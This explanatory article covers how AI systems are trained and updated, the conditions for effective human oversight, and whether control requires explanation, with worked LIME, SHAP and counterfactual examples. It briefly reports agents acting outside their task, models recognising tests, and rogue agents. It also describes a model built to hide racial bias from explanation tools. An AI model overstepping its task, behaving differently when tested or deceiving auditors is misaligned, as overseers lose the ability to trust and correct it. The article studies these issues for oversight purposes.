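# Keeping Humans in Control of AI Systems That Learn Faster Than They Can Be Explained

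## How AI systems learn, and what it means to explain and control them

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, an automatic process that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs score well on many examples. No one writes the resulting behaviour or can read it from those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Companies still use these systems to write software, read medical scans and choose what people see online, and they release new versions every few months or, in some cases, every few hours. Human control of AI concerns how people can direct, correct and stop systems that change this often and can't be read like code. The usual means are explanations of what a system did, monitoring, human review, rules about which actions need approval, checks on new versions, and the power to switch a system off or slow its development.

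### Training

The numbers that training adjusts are the model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them. During training the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word. A formula called the loss gives a high value when the model put a low probability on the word that actually came next. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. With $\theta$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss, one step is

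$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\nabla L$ collects the slopes for all the weights and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with fresh text over and over, and the model slowly gets better at prediction.

People choose the data, the loss function and the layout of the network, but not what any particular weight comes to do. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the trained network as a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called modern AI "grown more than designed", as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

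The training loss depends only on a model's outputs. Two sets of weights that give equally good predictions score the same, even if an engineer could follow only one of them, so training does not favour a tidy arrangement with grammar in one place and geography in another. Knowledge ends up spread across the network. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) adds that small changes to the weights can produce large changes in the model's internal activity, which makes careful edits harder. Researchers can make a network more readable by setting most of its weights to zero during training. This worked in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but it made the networks less capable, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained a challenge.

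### Three kinds of learning

People say that an AI system "learns" when they mean quite different processes, and a check that works for one can miss another entirely.

Most learning happens before release. A developer first pretrains a language model on text from the internet, as just described. Two shorter stages follow, which *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) lists as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The result is a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that stays the same until somebody trains it further, so the developer can test it for as long as seems necessary before anyone uses it.

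Retraining after release changes the weights of a system already in use. Training the largest models from scratch costs too much, so developers usually continue training the existing weights on new data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, treats this as the more practical way to update a model's knowledge. The main hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old behaviour. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) relates the damage to how much the update changes the model. Developers limit forgetting by mixing old data in with the new, or by freezing most of the weights and training only a small part. These methods do not eliminate it, so an update meant to teach a model recent news may alter how it handles something unrelated, and test results for the old checkpoint may not hold for the new one.

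A system can also adapt without changing its weights. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, may keep notes on earlier jobs, look up stored documents, or work from instructions that another program rewrites based on past mistakes. All of this enters the model as extra input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared such methods with retraining by turning standard tests into sequences in which new subjects arrived and facts went out of date. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, though it was sensitive to noise in the scores it trained on. Other kinds of change called for other methods, and external memory was enough for some.

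Stored memory complicates control because it can change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Two copies of the same tested model can behave differently because one has three months of notes and the other has none. If a bad habit comes from the notes, restoring earlier weights won't fix it; somebody would have to find and delete those notes.

### Explanation, interpretability and monitoring

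An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, in a form a person can use. A faithful explanation reports what actually caused the output. Suppose an AI system marks a spot on a chest scan as a likely tumour and explains that the spot has an irregular edge. A radiologist would find this sensible. But the model may have responded to a faint pattern left by the scanner in the cancer ward, where most patients have tumours. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful, even if the edge really is irregular. The difference between plausible and faithful explanations matters most when the system moves to a hospital with a different scanner.

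Interpretability research looks for explanations in a model's weights and internal activity. Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of trouble, and it doesn't require knowing the cause. For example, a hospital could count how often later biopsies contradict the AI's reports. It might then notice the scanner problem as a rise in errors months before anyone could explain it. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can read that text, although it may not be a faithful explanation.

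### Control as four conditions

"Meaningful human control", the most common phrase in policy debates, came out of arguments over autonomous weapons in the early 2010s. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) concedes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, offers a more workable definition, though its term is "effective human oversight". It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identifies four things a person needs to do that reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. These serve equally well as a definition of one person's control over a system.

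Causal power means that a person can make a relevant difference to an AI system or its effects. A radiologist who checks AI-drafted scan reports has it if she can change a report and the changed version reaches the treating doctor. Liu and Xu use nearly the same example, saying that when a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the revised result must take effect. If the software only logs the radiologist's correction and sends the original report to the ward, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

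Epistemic access means that the physician knows enough about the situation to make her decision. She needs the scan and the patient's history, some idea of which cases the AI gets wrong, and an understanding of what will happen if she amends the report. Her skill also matters, because a physician with long experience of a disease will more often recognise a wrong diagnosis. The definition does not require her to have perfect knowledge or to know how the network computes its answer. Sterz and colleagues list explainability as one possible aid among several, but whether control is possible without it is disputed.

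The radiologist must also have enough self-control to choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Boredom, or exhaustion at the end of a night shift, can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Overseeing an AI that is nearly always right is uneventful in the same way.

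The last condition is that the radiologist wants to do the job properly. A daily quota gives her a reason to approve reports too readily. So does having to write a justification each time she overrules the machine. Managers introduce this requirement to make her more accountable, but it can lead her to approve a report she knows is wrong.

The radiologist needs to meet all four conditions. However sharp, well rested and conscientious she is, she has no control if her button doesn't work. Each condition is also a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts. That is reasonable, though it means a hospital can use the definition to find weaknesses in its arrangement but not to certify that the arrangement is good enough.

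On the same account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A hospital that names a radiologist as the responsible person without giving her time or a working override has assigned her little more than blame. In the study *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one, and they also felt less knowledgeable. The study measured how knowledgeable participants felt, not what they knew, but the results suggest that taking away someone's power to act may also weaken their understanding of the situation.

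### Approving, watching and setting rules

How hard the four conditions are to meet depends on where in the process the person is involved. A hospital could hold every AI report until a radiologist signs it. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop", meaning the system can't proceed without a person's approval. The hospital could instead send reports straight to the wards while a radiologist follows them on a screen and recalls any that look wrong. The human is then "on the loop", and each action goes ahead unless somebody interrupts. A third option is for people who may never look at a scan to write rules in advance, such as sending every scan of a child to a radiologist and releasing routine follow-ups without review.

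Signing each report gives the radiologist the strongest causal power but takes the most attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and used a task the researchers had set up, but wherever the volume of work grows and the number of reviewers does not, reviewers have less time for each item and end up approving work they haven't properly checked.

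Watching the system takes less effort per case, but the person watching has to notice a problem in time to interrupt it, and can hardly use an override that is available for only a split second. Setting rules removes the time pressure but requires people to know in advance which cases will go wrong. A rule fitted to one version of the system may also stop fitting after the next update.

Liu and Xu would assign these roles by risk. The AI would decide alone in low-risk work such as data entry, propose decisions under human supervision in medium-risk work such as content moderation, and only advise in high-risk work such as controlling surgical robots or weapons. Matching the AI's role to the stakes is sensible, but the scheme doesn't address whether the humans in the high-risk tier have the time and knowledge to decide, which they need for their final authority to be real.

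### How fast the systems change

AI systems are harder to explain and control because they keep improving. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks their progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single scale. The version it described in mid-2026 used 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and gives more credit for success on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

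Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the previous record was 169. The new score is 24 points higher than GPT-5's fifteen months earlier, while a steady rise of 14 points a year would have added about 18. Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is one data point. The scores are also imprecise. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, ran from about 159 to 166.

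A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but Epoch AI offers one rough conversion. When the index was launched, an increase of 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. The index compares successive models on tests, so it does not measure how quickly any one system learns or how well people understand the models.

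The index can also overstate how useful the models are. Developers can tune a model to the tests, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is hard to verify. A single number also hides uneven skills. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch also tried six leading models, including the top two on the index, on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

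A second figure concerns the amount of work people have to oversee. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the figure measures running time, not achievement. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, or finish in one hour what would take a person a week. Kahn reported the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports.

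Other figures from OpenAI show that people still take part in the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The company says the overall pace of research will probably not keep up with such metrics, because other bottlenecks remain.

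Running time is quite a good measure of the burden on overseers, though. At 3.1 hours of agent activity per human working hour, each eight-hour day comes with nearly 25 hours of agent activity. Researchers who did nothing but watch would each have about three agents to follow at once.

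## Whether control requires explanation

Some people think control depends on explanation, because nobody can reliably correct a system without knowing why it behaves as it does. Some philosophers disagree and argue that good test results can justify using a system nobody can explain. Some computer scientists would avoid the problem by using only models simple enough to read. The dispute is harder to settle when systems change after testing, because test results and explanations both apply to the version that was tested or explained.

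### The argument from prediction

The argument that control requires explanation begins with the claim that correcting a system requires predicting its behaviour. Suppose a hospital's AI misses tumours in children, and engineers retrain it on more children's scans. The retraining corrects the system only if it does better on children it has never seen, without getting worse on adults, so the engineers need some way to predict how it will handle future cases. A radiologist who changes one wrong report needs no such prediction, because she is correcting only that output, and the system may make the same mistake again.

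Past behaviour is the obvious basis for prediction, and statistics shows how far it reaches. If a system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 cases. The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tests. A new scanner breaks that assumption, and so does a user who is trying to trick the system. More tests of the old kind don't help then, however many there are. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, reproduce a well-known example in which a change too small for a person to see turned an image recogniser's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Its accuracy on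 ordinary photographs gave no hint of this.

Developers of the largest models describe the same difficulty. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) compares studying AI that is "grown more than designed" to neuroscience, because researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model but can't fully describe how the whole works. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. There is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model extends what it has learned to situations outside its training, and Pachocki doubts that people will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In an incident he cites involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings, so a tester who had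 checked only that rule would have expected better behaviour.

Prediction gets harder still if a model can recognise a test. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models now know so much about their own situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraint. If that is right, the most important difference between a test and real use is one that the model can recognise and the tester may not see. The researcher still treats recent incidents with groups of rogue agents as strong evidence of what models will do.

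The last step of the argument is that only an explanation can supply what past behaviour leaves out. An engineer who knows that the hospital's model responds to a mark left by the scanner can predict that it will fail on a new scanner before anyone tries it. This shows that an explanation can help, but not that it is the only thing that can. People could instead limit the system to the kinds of case they have tested, check each output before relying on it, or choose a simpler system. Opponents of the argument mostly attack this step. Pachocki himself doesn't claim that only an explanation will work. Alignment methods are meant to get AI to try to do the right thing, and he says that testing whether they work is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main bet for such testing is to monitor what models write while they reason.

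In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", and they propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. "Understanding" here could mean understanding how a system works or understanding what it is doing. A tumour detector's workings are obscure, but any radiologist can understand its output. A chess program can run on code that its programmers understand line by line and still play moves they can't make sense of. Altman and Brockman's worry is closer to the chess case, because it concerns systems far more capable than people. Explaining such a system might not restore control over it, since people would also have to be able to follow the explanation.

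### Testing instead of explaining

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations, using examples from medicine. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked. They have given lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. In both cases doctors relied on evidence that the drug helped patients.

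London adds that plausible explanations have done harm when doctors trusted them before trials had tested them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

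London concludes that hospitals should judge an AI system much as they judge a drug, because knowledge of causes in medicine is so patchy. They should define its task, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with existing care in a trial that measures patient outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because patients can be harmed when a hospital gives up accuracy.

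Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a system's benefit depends on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs. A very accurate system that doctors misread or ignore could help patients less than a somewhat less accurate one that doctors understand. This is a good objection to choosing systems by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London's actual proposal, because a trial that measured patients' health would also detect harm from doctors misusing the system.

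The comparison with drugs is weakest for updates. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, so a trial from decades ago still applies. A retrained model differs from the one in the trial, and catastrophic forgetting can change behaviour that the update was not meant to affect. By the calculation above, a hospital that wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 must test each new version on 3,000 cases with known answers and find no failures, unless it has good reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour. It can rerun stored scans quickly. But if the update was meant to handle a new scanner, the stored scans come from the old one, and the hospital has to wait for biopsies to learn the right answers for the new scans. A system that changes every day would never finish such a trial. London's audits would catch some of the resulting errors, but only after the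 hospital had used the new version on patients.

Explanations, like test results, can go out of date when a system is updated. An explanation of how the March version of a system finds tumours is no better a guide to the April version than the March test results are, unless somebody checks that the April version still uses the same mechanism.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions the demand for explanation more directly, in a 2020 argument that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that it is often unclear whether they want to understand the training procedure, the finished model or one particular decision. People also tend to want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, which they may be able to get another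 way. A bank can check whether its loan model treats women worse than men by comparing the model's decisions on otherwise similar applicants, without knowing how it reaches them. Krishnan objects that people who call a lack of interpretability the problem have already settled on one solution.

Krishnan's approach works fairly well when the model is updated, because the bank can repeat the comparison for every new version. But it covers only the aims that somebody thought to measure. If an update causes the model to reject applicants from one district, a bank that compares only men and women may not notice.

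### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can read directly, and that explaining a black box doesn't make it acceptable. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the two always agreed, nobody would need the black box, and wherever they disagree the explanation is wrong. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate for data such as criminal records, in which each entry already means something to a person. One model she cites uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 factors.

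Weld and Bansal describe a larger readable model, which Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It has the form

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $y$ is the predicted risk (on a logarithmic scale) and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Each $x_j$ is a fact about the patient, such as age, and $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much this fact raises or lowers the risk. The $f_{ij}$ terms do the same for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The model has 56 of these components, and a doctor can look at them one by one.

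In one model of pneumonia risk, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Doctors know that asthma should make pneumonia more dangerous. When the researchers checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients had died less often because they typically received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on its test data, which came from patients who had received that care, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not. A doctor could correct the model by setting its asthma term to zero.

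London sees the same case differently. He says the model was right about who dies under standard care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who might need more than that. The mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care in the first place, because nobody had tested it for that decision. London is right about where the mistake lies, but doctors could notice it by reading the model. Records of past patients would probably not have revealed it, because hospitals had rarely left asthma patients untreated. A trial of the kind London recommends could have revealed it, but only by putting some of those patients at risk.

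Readable models also make updates easier to check. After retraining, doctors can compare the old and new curves to see what changed, which nobody can do with billions of weights. This takes time, so a model that retrained every hour would soon change faster than doctors could check it. Weld and Bansal add that a model becomes unreadable in practice if it has too many terms or terms its users don't understand.

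A bigger limit is that the pneumonia model works because its inputs are things like age and asthma. Nobody has built a comparably readable model that can hold a conversation or write software, and the sparse networks described earlier became less capable as they became easier to follow. For high-stakes work that needs such abilities, Rudin's advice amounts to not using AI at all. That may be sensible, but it doesn't help people control the large models that companies already use.

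### Machine-checked proofs

The clearest case of control without explanation comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which an internal research version of its model Claude had found and written. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979, and it is a counterpart of the P versus NP problem for calculations that use only addition and multiplication.

The standard example concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Choose one number from each row without using any column twice, and multiply your choices together. The permanent is the sum of these products over every possible set of choices:

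$$\operatorname{perm}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)}$$

Here $\sigma$ runs over the ways of assigning each row its own column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half the terms. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$ and the determinant is $ad - bc$. The determinant is quick to compute, but even the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows, as Naru News explains in *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026).

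VP is the class of polynomials that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. VNP is the class of polynomials that can be written as a sum, possibly an enormous one, of values of a polynomial in VP. The permanent belongs to VNP. The new theorem establishes that some polynomials in VNP are outside VP, so there is no efficient way to compute them.

Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Lean proof's size as roughly 73,000 lines in 324 files. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a professor or a random text generator wrote the proof. If the kernel accepts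 the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the files, provided the kernel has no bug.

Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said Claude's proof went far beyond the techniques previously available to mathematicians, as 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The kernel lets mathematicians rely on the result without knowing how Claude came up with it.

They still have to check that the theorem in the files is the one they care about. Lean can't detect a missing premise or an altered definition, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The usual definition of VP limits both the number of operations and the degree of the polynomials, meaning the highest power in them. As an invented example, suppose somebody included the degree limit in the definition of VP but left it out of VNP. Then $x^{2^n}$ would belong to VNP, since squaring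 $x$ repeatedly produces it in only $n$ multiplications. It would not belong to VP, because its degree, $2^n$, grows too fast. VP ≠ VNP would follow in a few lines and Lean would accept it, but the result would have no bearing on the permanent.

The words "over every field" in the title of Claude's paper need similar care. A field is a number system with the usual arithmetic, and in some fields $1 + 1 = 0$. Plus and minus are then the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem that the permanent is hard in every field would be false, and the proof has to use a different polynomial for those fields. Mathematicians can check such points by reading the final theorem and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than following all 73,000 lines.

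This form of control still works after any update to the model. If Anthropic retrains Claude, the proof will still be valid because its correctness doesn't depend on Claude's weights. But this control covers only the result. Lean doesn't check what an agent did while searching for the proof, such as whether it used a computer without permission.

Few other tasks have such a checker. Mathematicians can state exactly what counts as success, and a program can verify it from the text alone. Nobody can write a formal definition of a correct cancer diagnosis that a program could check against a scan. Doctors have to confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy or by seeing what happens to the patient. Software falls in between. Engineers can prove that code meets a specification, but somebody has to write the specification first, and what users want from a program is usually harder to pin down than a theorem.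 Weld and Bansal note a similar weakness in AI planning programs. Even when a program provably finds the best plan, the proof relies on a description of the available actions that is usually only approximate.

### Four jobs for an explanation

An explanation can help people predict what a system will do, find its faults, correct them, or hold somebody accountable. The case for needing an explanation is different for each of these purposes, and so is the kind that would be good enough.

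An explanation used for prediction has to hold in cases nobody has tried. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in its input will change its output. That standard is demanding, but the argument for explanation is strongest for prediction, because tests cover only the kinds of case they sample and few tasks have a checker like Lean. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem partly insofar as it undermines efforts to make them work outside the setting they were trained in. By Pachocki's account, nobody can yet explain a large model well enough to predict its behavior in this way.

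A rough explanation can help engineers find faults if it suggests where to look, because they can then test the suspicion directly. If an explanation suggests that a tumour detector is responding to the edge of the image, they can crop the edges and see whether its answers change. A wrong hint wastes an hour of their time. A falsely reassuring explanation is worse because it gives them no reason to run the test. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends approximate explanations on similar practical grounds, including that they can make doctors who work with AI more accurate.

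Engineers need an explanation that points to something they can change if they are to correct a fault at its cause. Doctors could remove the asthma error because the pneumonia model had an asthma term, and Weld and Bansal's definition also requires that people can reliably modify how a model responds. Large models rarely have a part that is so easy to adjust, so developers usually retrain them on better examples and test whether the fault has gone. This can work without an explanation, but it may leave the cause in place. For example, a detector that has learned to ignore one scanner's mark may still respond to another's.

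Accountability covers people's decisions as well as the system's. A patient harmed by a wrong report may want to know why the hospital relied on the AI and who agreed to that. The hospital can answer much of this by showing who approved the system, for what task and on what evidence. A faithful explanation of the report itself would also help, but a merely plausible one could mislead the patient and the court. Weld and Bansal cite research in which just giving people an explanation for a claim made them more likely to believe it. Because the system is updated, the hospital must also keep the checkpoint that produced the report and any stored notes the system was using. Without them, investigators can study only how the current version handles the scan.

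## Explanations of single decisions

When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know the reason for that decision, not how the whole system works. Several methods can produce such reasons even for models nobody can interpret. They change the inputs, record how the output changes and infer which inputs mattered. They don't require access to the model's weights, so a bank can run them again on every new version.

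### One loan refusal, explained three ways

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by comparing their debt $D$ with their yearly income $I$, both in thousands of euros:

$$f(I, D) = 100 - 100\,\frac{D}{I}$$

An applicant who earns €20,000 and owes €12,000 scores 40. The bank lends at 50 or above, so it refuses the loan. A real model would have many more inputs, and nobody could write it on one line. With this invented one, anybody can check the explanations against the formula.

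LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one case. The software invents many applicants who resemble the real one and runs the bank's model on each of them. It then looks for a simple formula $g$, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ runs over the invented applicants, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for those closer to the real one. If they all stay very close, the result is roughly

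$$g(I, D) = 40 + 3(I - 20) - 5(D - 12)$$

An extra €1,000 of income would add about 3 points, and €1,000 less debt would add 5. Euro for euro, debt matters more.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, treats the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings. The share of input $i$ is

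$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ come from the applicant. The others need stand-in values, and one way to get them is from a reference applicant, here somebody who earns €40,000 and owes €8,000. The bracket measures how much the score changes when input $i$ joins the group, and the fraction averages this over every order in which the inputs could join.

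Two inputs can join in only two orders, so each counts for half. The calculation needs four scores:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €40,000 (reference) | €8,000 (reference) | 80 |
| €20,000 (applicant) | €8,000 (reference) | 60 |
| €40,000 (reference) | €12,000 (applicant) | 70 |
| €20,000 (applicant) | €12,000 (applicant) | 40 |

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(60 - 80) + (40 - 70)\bigr] = -25$$

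$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(70 - 80) + (40 - 60)\bigr] = -15$$

The shares add up to −40, the difference between the real applicant's 40 and the reference applicant's 80. Shapley values always add up this way, which is much of their appeal. By this measure, income is the main reason for the refusal.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result. If only one input may change, the applicant would reach 50 by owing €2,000 less or earning €4,000 more. The change in debt is smaller, so the bank would write that it would have granted the loan if she had owed €10,000 instead of €12,000.

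### Why the explanations disagree

All three explanations are calculated correctly, but SHAP identifies income as the main reason, while LIME and the counterfactual identify debt. They differ because LIME measured how steeply the score changes close to the applicant, SHAP compared her with somebody much richer, and the counterfactual measured the distance to the bank's cut-off. An applicant who hears only that income was the main reason might look for a better-paid job when repaying €2,000 of debt would have been enough.

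The settings matter as much as the choice of method. If the reference applicant earns €24,000 and owes €6,000, the same Shapley calculation gives −7.5 for income and −27.5 for debt, which reverses their ranking. Nothing in the model determines which reference is right. LIME's results depend on how far the invented applicants may differ from the real one, and because the software draws them at random, two runs can give different answers. A bank could try several settings and send out the explanation least likely to cause a complaint.

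Rudin's objection to simplified copies of a model applies to LIME. The formula above predicts a score of 100 if the applicant's income doubles, but the bank's model would give 70. SHAP reproduces the score exactly, but the number of groups $S$ doubles with every input, to more than a million for 20 inputs, so the software often has to estimate the shares from a sample. Both methods also run the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's behaviour on these may have little relation to its behaviour on real people. Some versions of SHAP use only realistic combinations, but they can assign a share to an input the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses.

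Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could exploit the artificial records LIME and SHAP use to explain a model's decisions. They built a model that discriminated by race on real records but not on inputs that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP relied mostly on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, so their explanations could hide the discrimination.

A counterfactual is easier to verify, because the bank can run the model once on the changed application and see whether it is approved. But the counterfactual covers only that change. If the model also deducted points for the applicant's district, the advice about debt could still be correct, and she would never learn of the deduction.

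Counterfactuals also go out of date, which hurts the people who act on them. Suppose the bank raises its cut-off to 55 in its next update. The applicant who saved for a year and repaid €2,000 now scores 50, and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed to repay €3,000. The bank could honour its earlier explanation for a fixed period, but then it would have to keep the old version and apply it to her.

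### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) statistically combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these yielded 370 effect sizes.

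The effect size was Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both features.

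That advice goes slightly beyond the result. A non-significant difference doesn't show that explanations have no effect, and this one comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The researchers suspect that explanations may work for some types of AI and not others, but they had too few studies to test this. They also measured average performance, whereas a hospital may care most about rare, terrible mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting errors from the more demanding aim of having a human and an AI perform better together than either could alone. An explanation might help people detect errors even when the human and AI together perform worse than the AI alone.

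The results did depend on who was better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

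Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who outperform the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, it becomes harder for explanations to help as AI improves, because they would have to make up for judgement that reviewers increasingly lack.

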